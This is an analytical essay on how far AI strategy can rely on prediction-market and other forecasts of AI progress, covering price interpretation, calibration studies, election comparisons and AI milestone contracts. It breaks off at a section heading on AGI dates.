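# How far AI strategy should rely on prediction market forecasts of AI progress

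## What is a prediction market, and which AI questions does it answer?

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Since the payout is fixed, people read the price as a probability, so a one-dollar contract trading at 30 cents implies a 30% chance of the event. Researchers have studied such markets since the Iowa Electronic Markets began trading contracts on US elections in 1988. In 2007 the economist Kenneth Arrow, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and other scholars published a statement arguing that prediction markets could substantially improve public and private decisions.

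The markets have since become large. Dan Schwarz, who set up Google's current internal prediction market, wrote in the magazine Asterisk (2026) that the public venues Polymarket and Kalshi handle billions of dollars in bets each month. By his count, roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading is on sport, and over 80% of Polymarket's is on sport, cryptocurrency prices or elections.

A small part of the money is bet on questions about artificial intelligence. Traders bet on which company will have the best model at the end of the month, when a lab will release its next system, and whether a company will announce "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI system as smart as a person). People who set AI research priorities, make grants or write AI policy need views on similar topics, so they may want to use a public forecast that changes with the news. Whether they should rely on it depends on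 how traders arrive at the number and exactly which event it refers to.

### How a contract gets its price

For example, in November 2026 Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered eight outcomes. Seven were ranges for the value of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, when it first sells shares to the public, and the eighth was no sale by the end of 2027. A "Yes" share in the range from $1.50 to $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents, and a "No" share cost 37.3 cents. Each Yes share pays $1 if the valuation falls in that range, and each No share pays $1 if it doesn't. A Yes buyer risks 68.3 cents to gain 31.7, which makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance is above 68.3%. Holders can also sell before the outcome is known, to lock in a profit or limit a loss.

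Traders bet against each other. If one person bids 65 cents for Yes and another bids 35 cents for No, the exchange takes the combined dollar, issues one share of each kind, and later pays the dollar to whoever was right. The exchange lists all standing offers in an order book. Someone who wants to trade immediately takes the best offer on the list. A large order uses up the best offer and then takes worse ones, which moves the price. Liquidity is how much people can trade before the price moves by a given amount. Volume is the total that people have traded over a period, and it can be large even when liquidity is low.

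The headline probability is usually the midpoint between the best prices for buying and selling Yes. Here those prices were 68.3 and 62.7 cents, so Polymarket displayed 65.5%. The lower price came from an offer to sell No at 37.3 cents, which is equivalent to an offer to buy Yes at 62.7 cents. Elsewhere the same page showed the chance as 68% and as 62.8%. Buying one Yes share in each of the eight outcomes would have cost $1.14, for a certain return of $1. Small differences between such prices carry no information, so a move from 64% to 67% is probably noise.

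Every contract ends with a resolution, a ruling under written criteria on whether the event happened and who is paid. Kalshi rules on its own contracts, using sources named in each contract. Polymarket relies on an outside system called UMA. Somebody proposes an answer, which stands if nobody disputes it. A disputed answer can go to a vote among holders of UMA's digital token. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of past rulings, advises traders to consult the written criteria first and to use precedents only for cases the criteria do not fully cover. It also warns that interpretations may change over time. Traders are therefore betting on a ruling, which can differ from what happened when the criteria are loosely worded.

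The reason to expect the price to be useful comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that market prices combine knowledge no central planner could collect, because it is scattered among many people. Suppose a supplier knows of a delayed chip order and sells, while a software tester has seen an impressive early model and buys. Each trade moves the price a little, and neither trader has to explain why they made it. Uninformed traders tend to lose money to informed ones, which gives them a reason to stay away. The argument holds only to the extent that informed people trade.

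### Price and average belief

When a contract trades at 60 cents, traders' average estimate of the event's probability may not be 60%. The economist Charles Manski showed this in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), a working paper that became a journal article in 2006. He assumed that traders are indifferent to risk, that each is too small to move the price, and that their budgets are unrelated to their beliefs. Such traders put their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced.

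Suppose ten traders have $10 each. Six think an event is 65% likely, and four think it is 5% likely. At a price of 60 cents, the six spend their $60 on 100 Yes shares, and the four spend their $40 on 100 No shares at 40 cents. Each Yes share has a matching No share, so the price can stay at 60 cents, even though the average belief is 41%. If the six instead think the event is 99% likely and the four think it is 55% likely, they make the same trades at the same price, but the average belief is 81%.

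In general, the price *p* settles where it equals the share of traders whose belief is above *p*. The average belief can lie anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². At 60 cents, the average is lowest when the 60% who buy have beliefs barely above the price and everyone else is at zero, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It is highest when the buyers are certain and the rest are barely below the price, which gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. Manski's example was a contract on Saddam Hussein's removal from power by June 2003. It traded at 75 cents in October 2002, so the average belief could have been anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The range is widest at 50 cents and narrows as the price approaches zero or a dollar.

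In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, one of two replies to Manski, the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz argued that across a broad class of models the price is usually close to traders' mean belief. How close depends mainly on how much traders dislike risk and how their beliefs are spread. If each of the ten traders above bought or sold shares in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price, instead of staking everything, the price in the first case would settle at 41 cents, the average of their beliefs. Cautious people bet more like this, so Manski's range looks like an outer limit rather than a typical error.

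The other reply, *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the paper something of a red herring, because the important question is whether the price predicts the event, and Manski had not shown that another way of pooling information predicts better. This seems right for someone choosing a research priority. If events priced at 60% happen 60% of the time, the psychology of traders matters little. But Manski's result does show that a price can't be read as an opinion poll. A price near 50 cents could mean that traders generally agree the event is about equally likely to happen or not, or that they are split into two opposing camps, each nearly certain. A grantmaker might well want to respond differently in each case.

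### Scores and kinds of platform

Forecasters mostly use two measures of how well prices predict events. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If 100 contracts trade at 70 cents and 62 of them pay out, the calibration error is 70% − 62% = 8 percentage points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

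Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Calibration and the Brier score can disagree. For example, a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score rewards forecasts that are close to 0% or 100% and turn out right.

These scores apply to any source of probabilities, including the different kinds of site that people often call "prediction markets". Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. Manifold uses play money that users cannot freely cash out, so its traders have less to lose by being careless. Its users write their own questions, so it covers many topics that Polymarket and Kalshi do not.

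Metaculus is a crowd forecasting platform, not a market. It scores and pools people's stated probabilities without any trading, so Manski's problem does not arise, because there is no price from which to infer beliefs. However, the forecaster Nuño Sempere notes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that the scoring on Metaculus encourages people to forecast on many questions, which leaves fairly little time to research each one, and that forecasting platforms pay badly or not at all.

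### What people can bet on

Prediction markets offer contracts on a range of AI questions, but many attract little trading. In April 2026 Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a listing of Polymarket contracts with the AI tag, showed $2.29 million of volume from about 6,250 traders. It included a contract on whether a moratorium on AI data centres would pass before 2027. Contracts on model releases draw far more money. The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI* reported that bets on a single OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million, while Struct's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, a Polymarket contract on a benchmark score, had drawn $89,000 from 378 traders.

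Prediction markets also cover what AI companies will do. On 10 October 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors in AI infrastructure that the figure was far too high to ignore, but did not explain what would count as a pause. A two-week stop to one training run would have very different implications for a chip supplier or a regulator than an open-ended halt to all training, and only the market's resolution criteria could establish which one traders were pricing.

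Disaster contracts are the hardest to list. *Kalshi, Utah, And The Consequences Of Playing Chicken With States* (Gouker, 2026) reported in November that the US Senate had passed a bill banning bets on death, assassination and war. If the bill becomes law, it could prevent at least American exchanges from listing many of the contracts that researchers on catastrophic AI risk most want.

The press covers the "best model" contracts most. In mid-October 2026, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%, according to 吳's *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (2026). 吳 interpreted these prices as a judgement of the companies' strength in AI development.

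Polymarket's year-end contract on which company has the best AI model is much narrower than that question suggests. Under the rules in Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, the winner is the company in first place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes between their answers. If the other tiebreakers don't settle a tie, the winner is decided by "alphabetical order of company names as listed in this market group", so Google would beat xAI.

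Strategists, the people who set priorities for AI research or policy, usually want to know which lab is closest to an important capability, how large its lead is, and what it has not yet released. The contract covers none of these. It pays the same whether the lead is one point or a hundred, and models that a lab keeps for internal use cannot appear on the leaderboard.

The Arena score contract looks closer to a measure of progress, since it pays if any model reaches a stated score by 31 December 2026. But Arena scores are relative ratings based on how often one model's answers beat another's, so a higher score does not directly show that AI can do a new task. According to the rules as Struct records them, this contract resolves to "No" if the leaderboard goes offline permanently, whereas the year-end contract would use another source. The price could therefore fall because traders expect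 slower progress or because they doubt the leaderboard will stay online.

Kalshi lists a contract that avoids the voting problem. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes a bet on which company's model will lead the coding average on LiveBench, a benchmark that scores models on set tasks, with questions regularly rewritten so that models cannot simply memorise answers. The deadline is 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. In August traders priced Anthropic at nearly 60 cents, whereas a panel of eight experts slightly favoured OpenAI, giving it 36.7% to Anthropic's 35%.

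The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to a company that Kalshi had not listed, in which case all nine existing contracts would pay nothing. This was plausible because a model from the unlisted company Abacus.AI, adapted from the Chinese model Kimi K3, was fifth on the board at the time. An outsider overtaking the leading labs would matter to anyone planning regulation around a short list of companies.

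### "AGI" in a contract

The questions strategists care about most tend to use terms with no settled definition. Sempere cites a colleague, Misha Yagudin, who knew of at least five ways to turn "human-level AGI" into a question with a definite answer. Exchanges have mostly avoided this problem by basing payouts on announcements.

Kalshi's broadest contract of this kind pays if any company "officially announces that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". The announcement must use the term itself, so claims of "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" systems do not count. The company can be public or private, but its identity must be verifiable and at least two of the listed news sources must cover its finances or profile. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* reproduces the contract in full.

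*Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (ClearMarket, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract that covers only OpenAI. The contract pays if the company or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence (AGI)". Official information from OpenAI is the main source, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". ClearMarket, which grades contracts for clarity, gave this one a C because the rules don't specify what happens if the sources conflict.

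| Contract | What has to happen | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, any company (June 2026) | A company announces that it has achieved "AGI" | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 |
| Kalshi, OpenAI (April 2026) | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
| Polymarket, OpenAI (June 2026) | OpenAI announces that it has created AGI | 12% before 2027 |
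| Manifold | AGI arises | About even odds by 2036 |

The second row comes from Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and the last from The Information. Someone who looked only at the first row would conclude that AGI will probably arrive before 2029, while someone who looked only at Manifold would say around 2036. Part of the gap may come from the different dates of the prices and the different people who trade on each site, but much of it probably comes from the wording. A company can announce AGI for publicity or fundraising while its systems fall well short of what a safety researcher means by the term. It can also build such a system and call it something else or say nothing, in which case Kalshi's contract pays nothing.

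If no company makes the announcement before 2029, the prices in the first row imply a 19% chance of one during 2029 (7 points out of the remaining 36). If none comes that year either, the implied chance during 2030 is only 7% (2 out of 29). Few accounts of how technology advances would have the chance fall by more than half in a year. Perhaps traders think that companies which have not used the word by 2029 will have dropped it, or perhaps hardly anyone trades the later dates. Either way, the series is a poor basis for AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach stated levels of capability). Kalshi also bars anyone with material non-public information from trading the contract. The rule is sensible for fairness, but it excludes the lab employees whose private knowledge would, on Hayek's argument, improve the price most.

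As a partial remedy, Sempere points to a method from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The method is to ask several overlapping questions, each covering part of a vague concept, and combine the answers into an index. This takes more resources, and forecasters find sets of near-identical questions dull. Some concepts, such as "disempowering humanity", also stay ambiguous no matter how many questions are asked.

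### Schwarz's verdict

Schwarz's article in Asterisk is the most direct appraisal of these markets so far. He went through about 194,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts from January 2024 to early March 2026 and kept 6,797 that might be useful to somebody other than a bettor. AI made up a tiny share. He found "some dozens" of contracts, with $25 million in volume, about which labs would have the top models on certain dates. By comparison, he counted 196 contracts on tariff policy, with $144 million in volume, which he thought were producing new and accurate information that businesses could act on.

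He judged the AI contracts too low-quality to be useful to anyone making a decision, whether a person choosing a model, a firm choosing a supplier or a policymaker choosing a regulation. His main example was Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" He said it covers too short a period to guide a decision and uses the Arena leaderboard, whose votes AI experts do not regard as a credible measure. He thought the exchanges host such contracts to serve bettors.

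Schwarz based this verdict on reading the questions, not on his statistical work on trading volume and accuracy. He also has a stake in it, because his company, FutureSearch, provides AI forecasters that compete with prediction markets. These are AI systems set up to research questions and give probabilities. The contracts above still largely support his verdict, but for a broader reason than the two he gives. Neither of his objections applies to the LiveBench contract, which runs for months and relies on scored tasks, yet it still shows only which listed company is ahead on one test at one moment.

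Release dates are the most likely exception. A government body that has to test new models for dangerous capabilities needs to know when they will arrive, and a market's odds of a release next month could help it schedule staff.

Schwarz allows that better AI markets could emerge, since there is demand for information about the technology. Sempere gives examples of questions they might cover, such as whether a particular safety research agenda will succeed or whether a funder will renew its support for a given safety organisation. These questions bear directly on a grantmaker's choices. Sempere adds that they might be worse as forecasting questions, and it is not obvious that enough people would want to bet on them.

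## How accurate are market prices on questions other than AI?

Most of the evidence on the accuracy of prediction markets comes from sport, elections, weather and finance, where many thousands of contracts have resolved. In all four subjects, events with higher prices happen more often. But a price of 70 cents does not always mean a 70% chance, and the size of the error depends on the subject and on how long the contract has left to run.

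### Correcting a price

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured calibration with 353 million trades on about 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts, up to the end of 2025. Le grouped the trades by subject, time left and trade size, looked at how often the events in each group happened, and fitted this formula:

logit(*P*) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*)

Here *p* is the price, *P* is the actual chance of the event, and logit(*x*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, *x*/(1 − *x*). The intercept *a* moves every probability up or down, to account for groups where "Yes" wins more or less often than prices imply. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, prices match frequencies. The slope *b* is above 1 when prices are too close to 50%, so that favourites win more often than their prices imply and outsiders less often, and below 1 when prices are too far from 50%.

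When *a* is 0, the formula raises the odds to the power *b*. A political contract that trades at 70 cents a week before it resolves has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. Le's slope for such contracts is 1.83, and 2.33 to the power 1.83 is about 4.7. Odds of 4.7 to 1 are a probability of about 83%. A weather contract at the same price in its last hour has a slope of 0.69, which gives about 64%, nearly 20 percentage points lower.

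These are Le's slopes for Kalshi at five of the nine horizons in the study:

| Subject | Last hour | 1–2 days | 2–7 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sport | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
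| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

The mean slope across all groups is 0.99 in the last hour before resolution and 1.32 more than a month before. Prices are therefore about right just before resolution and too close to 50% long before it. The pattern is clearest in sport, where slopes are 1.74 more than a month before the event but near 1 in the last week, when scores, statistics and injury reports are public and easy to interpret.

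Weather prices are too extreme in the last two days, perhaps because traders overreact to forecasts. Political prices are too close to 50% at almost every horizon. Le found the same on Polymarket, where the average slope for political markets was 1.45. Le tentatively suggests that politics attracts people with strong, opposing convictions, whose bets keep the price near 50%.

Political prices on Kalshi are poorly calibrated but fairly informative, even without correction. The average gap between the price and how often events happened was 11.7 percentage points in politics, against 0.8 in sport. Politics still had the better Brier score, 0.119 against 0.185, because its prices were much better at separating the events that happened from those that didn't. Many political outcomes may also be easier to foresee than a football result. Miscalibration accounts for only 0.024 of the 0.119, and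 a user who knew the right correction could remove that part.

### Longshots

Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95, where a large share of contracts trade. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) includes them. It uses 313,972 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025, counting both sides of each contract, and about two-thirds of them are below about 10 cents or above 90. For each contract, it uses the last price before closing and, where possible, the price at the same time on each of the ten previous days.

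They found that prices were good predictors overall and became more accurate each day as closing approached. But they also found a clear favourite-longshot bias, with prices too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. When a contract's price is low, even a small error in cents can cause a large percentage loss. For example, if contracts at 5 cents win 3% of the time, their buyers lose 40% of what they paid on average.

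Buyers who accepted an offer already on the order book lost 31% on average, and those who posted an offer and waited lost about 10%. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the whole pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small chances. The bias appeared in every year they studied, though it looked weaker in 2025.

A price of 4 cents is good evidence that an event is unlikely but poor evidence of how unlikely it is. A rise from 2 to 6 cents therefore does not show that the risk has tripled.

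Research that covers only Polymarket is also fairly favourable. Felix Reichenbach, who studied the exchange with the finance professor Martin Walther, said that prediction markets could have "practical value for investors", according to Investment Officer, a financial news site. Le groups their study with others that found prices informative but biased enough to matter economically.

### Which correction to use

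The corrections in Le's table are given to two decimal places, but they are not settled enough to apply to any price without caution, even in politics. Le found politics to be by far the worst calibrated subject, whereas Bürgi and colleagues found the bias to be, if anything, weaker in politics than in most other subjects.

Much of this disagreement may come from how the studies weight their data. Bürgi and colleagues counted each contract's price once a day. Le's table gives more weight to larger trades, and the large political trades on Kalshi took place at prices that were especially skewed toward 50 cents. If every trade counts equally, Le's political slope for contracts two to seven days from closing drops by 0.54, to about 1.29. The 70-cent contract then corresponds to a probability of about 75%, not 83%.

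The slopes also vary a lot within politics. Contracts on the Electoral College had slopes between 1.53 and 2.87, depending on the time left, while contracts on the Trump administration ranged from 0.54 to 1.64. The second group is probably more relevant to predicting what a government will do about AI, but it isn't clear in which direction to correct its prices. Le also estimates that roughly half of the variation in slopes between groups is noise, because many trades concern the same event and so provide little independent evidence.

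Le's six subjects do not include AI. Polymarket contracts on technology launches fell into a residual category, with celebrity events and memes, that Le did not analyse. Le also tested whether the pattern in some subjects could predict the slopes in a subject left out of the calculation, and it predicted them poorly. The table therefore provides no sound way to correct the prices of AI contracts. For AI, it supports at most a general expectation that prices far from resolution are too close to 50%.

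### The 2024 US elections

Besides calibration, a strategist will usually want to know whether another forecast would have been better than the market's. Elections are the best place to check because statisticians publish daily poll-based probabilities for the same races that people bet on.

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, a working paper from October, compared market prices with three poll-based models over the last month of the 2024 campaign. They used data that Kalshi supplied. For each day and contest they calculated a Brier score, and then averaged the scores:

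| Forecaster | President, national | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| The Economist (model) | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (model) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

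Every market did better than every model in the national race. Crane and Strumpf also found that someone who believed a model and bet against Kalshi whenever the two disagreed would have lost between 92 cents and the whole dollar for each dollar staked on that race, depending on the model.

These results are not decisive, because the national column rests on a single outcome. Donald Trump's average price over the month was between 57 and 60 cents on the markets without tight betting limits, and the models gave him 50% or 51%. Trump won, so the higher forecasts necessarily scored better. If Kamala Harris had won, a steady forecast of 57% for Trump would have scored about 0.32 and a steady 50% would have scored 0.25, so the models would have scored better. The battleground states add less evidence than seven independent outcomes would, since Trump won all seven and the results in such states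 tend to move together.

The Senate races are more varied, and the markets had only a small advantage in them. Kalshi and Polymarket scored 0.090 and FiveThirtyEight scored 0.094. Someone who bet on FiveThirtyEight's Senate forecasts against Kalshi would still have made 5 cents per dollar.

In the House races, however, FiveThirtyEight's model was more accurate than Kalshi. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts six days before the election, and they attracted only $236,000 in total, compared with $168 million on the two main presidential contracts. FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241, which was barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Kalshi did better in only four districts. Someone who bet according to the model would have made 58 cents per dollar. Crane and Strumpf attribute Kalshi's poor performance to how little money was at stake, but they acknowledge that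 the sample is too small to rule out chance.

### Other elections

The 2024 result looks less typical when compared with the 2022 and 2026 midterm elections. In 2022, FiveThirtyEight's model was more accurate than Manifold, Polymarket and PredictIt, according to Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem*.

Markets had mixed results in the 2026 elections. The New York Times found that they did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the race, then pulled ahead near Election Day as the polls became stale (quoted in Political Wire, *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?*, 2026). The pollster G. Elliott Morris, who runs FiftyPlusOne, the model that ranked first in the analysis, adds that the markets' late lead was in individual races, not in predicting which party would control each chamber (*The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, 2026).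 Morris argues that early accuracy matters more because campaigns and investors decide where to put their resources months before the vote. Most research funding decisions are also made well in advance.

McClure (2026), in *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, was surprised to find that Polymarket beat Silver Bulletin's new House model in 2026. This is some evidence that the 2024 failure on House districts happened because the contracts were new and tiny, rather than because of anything about House races.

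The strongest advantage of markets may be that nobody has to pick a model in advance. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) reports that on the eve of the 2026 vote, Silver Bulletin gave Democrats an 82% chance of winning the Senate and The Economist gave them about 50%. Kalshi and Polymarket were both at about 76%, and Democrats won. Someone who relied on the markets got a reasonable forecast without knowing which model to trust.

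The press also reports individual misses. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal article on surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. A list of surprises is weak evidence that prices are inaccurate, since candidates at 70 cents should lose 30% of the time. Checking whether favourites lost more often than their prices implied would require the full set of contracts.

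### Two ways to count a correct forecast

Crane and Strumpf rank PredictIt below Kalshi and Polymarket, but Clinton and Huang (2025), studying the same election in *Prediction Markets?*, rank it far above both. They analysed more than 2,500 political markets over the final five weeks of the 2024 campaign and report that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. PredictIt was the smallest of the three and limited each trader to $850 per contract.

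In Clinton and Huang's figures, a market counts as correct if its price was on the right side of 50 cents, so a price of 51 cents for the winner counts the same as a price of 99. The price of 99 would get a much better Brier score.

A count of this kind depends heavily on how hard the questions are. If one exchange lists 100 contracts at 67 cents and 67 pay out, while another lists 100 at 93 cents and 93 pay out, both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets 67% right and the second 93%. Polymarket and Kalshi listed many more contracts than PredictIt on questions such as the exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a particular word, and these contracts had the worst record. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that once Clinton and Huang allowed for the type of market, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly, though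 PredictIt stayed ahead.

That adjustment compares broad types of question. When Crane and Strumpf compared identical questions on the same days, PredictIt's advantage disappeared. PredictIt scored 0.193 to Kalshi's 0.182 in Georgia and Wisconsin, and 0.119 to 0.117 in two Senate races. These are very few contests, but a matched comparison is more useful than a count across different lists of questions for deciding which exchange to trust on a given question.

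Kalshi's head of media relations, Jack Such, rejected the study and argued that calibration is the true measure of accuracy. He said Kalshi is "almost perfectly accurate" by that measure, according to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*. Le's figures support this for sport, which makes up most of Kalshi's trading, but not for politics. An exchange can have excellent calibration overall because of its basketball contracts and still be poorly calibrated on a particular subject.

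Clinton replied that accuracy mattered less to the paper than its finding that different exchanges set different prices for the same event, and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. If traders were responding to political news, prices for the same contract should have moved together across exchanges. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of a Harris win and a Trump win did not add up to a dollar. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, considers this frequent enough to matter to anyone who bases decisions on the displayed probability.

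This does not conflict with Crane and Strumpf's results, because a price can be roughly right for a month and still move up and down for no good reason. Kalshi's and Polymarket's average prices for a Trump win differed by only 2.4 percentage points. An average over several days, preferably across several exchanges, is therefore a better guide than one day's change on one exchange.

### Markets and superforecasters

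Instead of using a market or a poll, an organisation can pool people's stated probabilities, as Metaculus does, or ask only superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), a research paper on forecasting tournaments, found that markets and pooled forecasts were equally good at identifying elite forecasters. In both systems, a small crowd of these forecasters did better than a large open one. The paper therefore advises managers to find such people and rely on them, and treats the choice between markets and pooled forecasts as less important.

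The paper also compared the order book, which Kalshi and Polymarket use, with a design in which a formula always provides a price, so people can trade even when nobody else wants to. The formula-based design gave more accurate forecasts, especially on questions with little trading.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 races on the day before the vote. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 (lower is better). Alaska was still undecided, but superforecasters would stay ahead with either result. This is modest evidence, because Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so was grading its own product, and because the races were all decided on a single night when many swung the same way.

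The forecasts fit Le's finding that political prices are too close to 50%. Superforecasters gave the Democratic candidates an 85% chance in Ohio and 84% in Michigan, where Polymarket had 74% and 75%. Applying Le's average political slope for Polymarket to those two prices gives 82% and 83%, close to the superforecasters' forecasts. Both candidates won. In Iowa, the same correction would have made Polymarket slightly less accurate by lowering the eventual winner's chance from 43% to 40%. Superforecasters had 52%. So some of the superforecasters' advantage could have come from a simple adjustment that anyone can make to a price, and some from better judgement about a particular race.

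### The events that markets predict well

The contracts with the best record are on frequent, widely followed events that resolve quickly. Sports leagues play many games a week, and Kalshi lists temperature contracts for several cities every day. Traders learn from their mistakes within hours, and researchers have enough outcomes to measure how wrong the prices were. In Bürgi and colleagues' data, the most common contract was open for only 24 hours, and all prices were from the last ten days before closing. The evidence that Kalshi's prices are good predictors therefore mostly covers forecasts made a week or less ahead.

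Elections are less frequent, but hundreds of races take place on one day, pollsters measure opinion for months beforehand, and a presidential race attracts enough money for traders to profit from careful research. Markets on the 2024 House districts had polls to draw on and resolved quickly, but they attracted almost no money, and their prices were poor forecasts.

Some AI contracts meet these conditions fairly well. A monthly contract on the top spot of a public leaderboard resolves soon, and anyone can follow the scores. A contract on whether a company will announce AGI before 2030 has a large following, but it takes years to resolve, and there is no series of similar announcements to check the price against. A contract on how an unreleased model will do in a safety test also has no series of similar cases, and few people outside the lab have any information to trade on.

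## How well have markets and other forecasters predicted AI progress?

Most scored forecasts of AI progress come from surveys and expert panels, not from prediction markets, where many AI contracts have few traders or have not resolved yet. Markets can be judged only on individual questions that have both an old price and an outcome. They overestimated progress on some of those questions and underestimated it on others. Most surveys and panels expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

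### Market prices on AI milestones

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, offers the clearest test. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the model had worked under the same rules as human contestants, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no internet. Two days later Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the contest's coordinators had given an advanced version of Gemini 35 points out of 42, also enough for gold.

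Manifold's traders had grown more doubtful over time. The price in *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* was 77% when 52 people had traded, 69% at 142 traders, 44% at 294 and 38% at 318, the last recorded price before the contest. A 38% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.38, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The early price of 77% would have scored 0.05, so the forecast got worse as more people traded and more recent information became available.

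But 38% may have been a reasonable estimate. Both companies' models solved the same five problems out of six, which was just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) attributes the result to luck in the choice of problems. The five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI system had solved. If the contest had included a second very hard problem, neither model would have won gold and the traders' forecast would have looked good.

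Polymarket had a contract on the same event, with about $1 million of volume. In its last trades a Yes share cost 0.1 cents, although two companies had reached gold-medal scores in July. The headline question was whether any AI would get a gold medal, but according to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, the ruling depended on two outside prize competitions, and traders evidently expected neither to declare a winner. A smaller question, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), resolved to No because it covered only models that people outside the lab could use. Someone who checked only these two contracts would have concluded that AI had failed at the IMO.

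Traders sometimes expect too much of AI, as Manifold's did on FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. In Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, traders gave a 59% chance to scores above 50%, and only 12% to the range from 40% to 45%. Only 14 people traded, and it is unclear when during the year they last set these prices, so this is weak evidence about markets in general.

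The largest surprise was in research mathematics. In September 2026 an OpenAI system appears to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Manifold had listed a solution with AI help among its possible events for 2026, but the best-documented forecasts come from surveys. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for an achievement of this kind was about 2054. Todd, a writer on AI who expected faster progress than most, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

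Contracts on model releases and on which company has the best model attract the most money, but there is the least evidence about their accuracy. They resolve often enough for researchers to measure their calibration properly, yet Le's study left out contracts on technology launches. Even a good record would show only that traders can tell which company is about to lead, not how fast the whole field is moving. If one company leads for most of the year, twelve monthly contracts also provide much less evidence than twelve independent events would.

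### Dates for AGI

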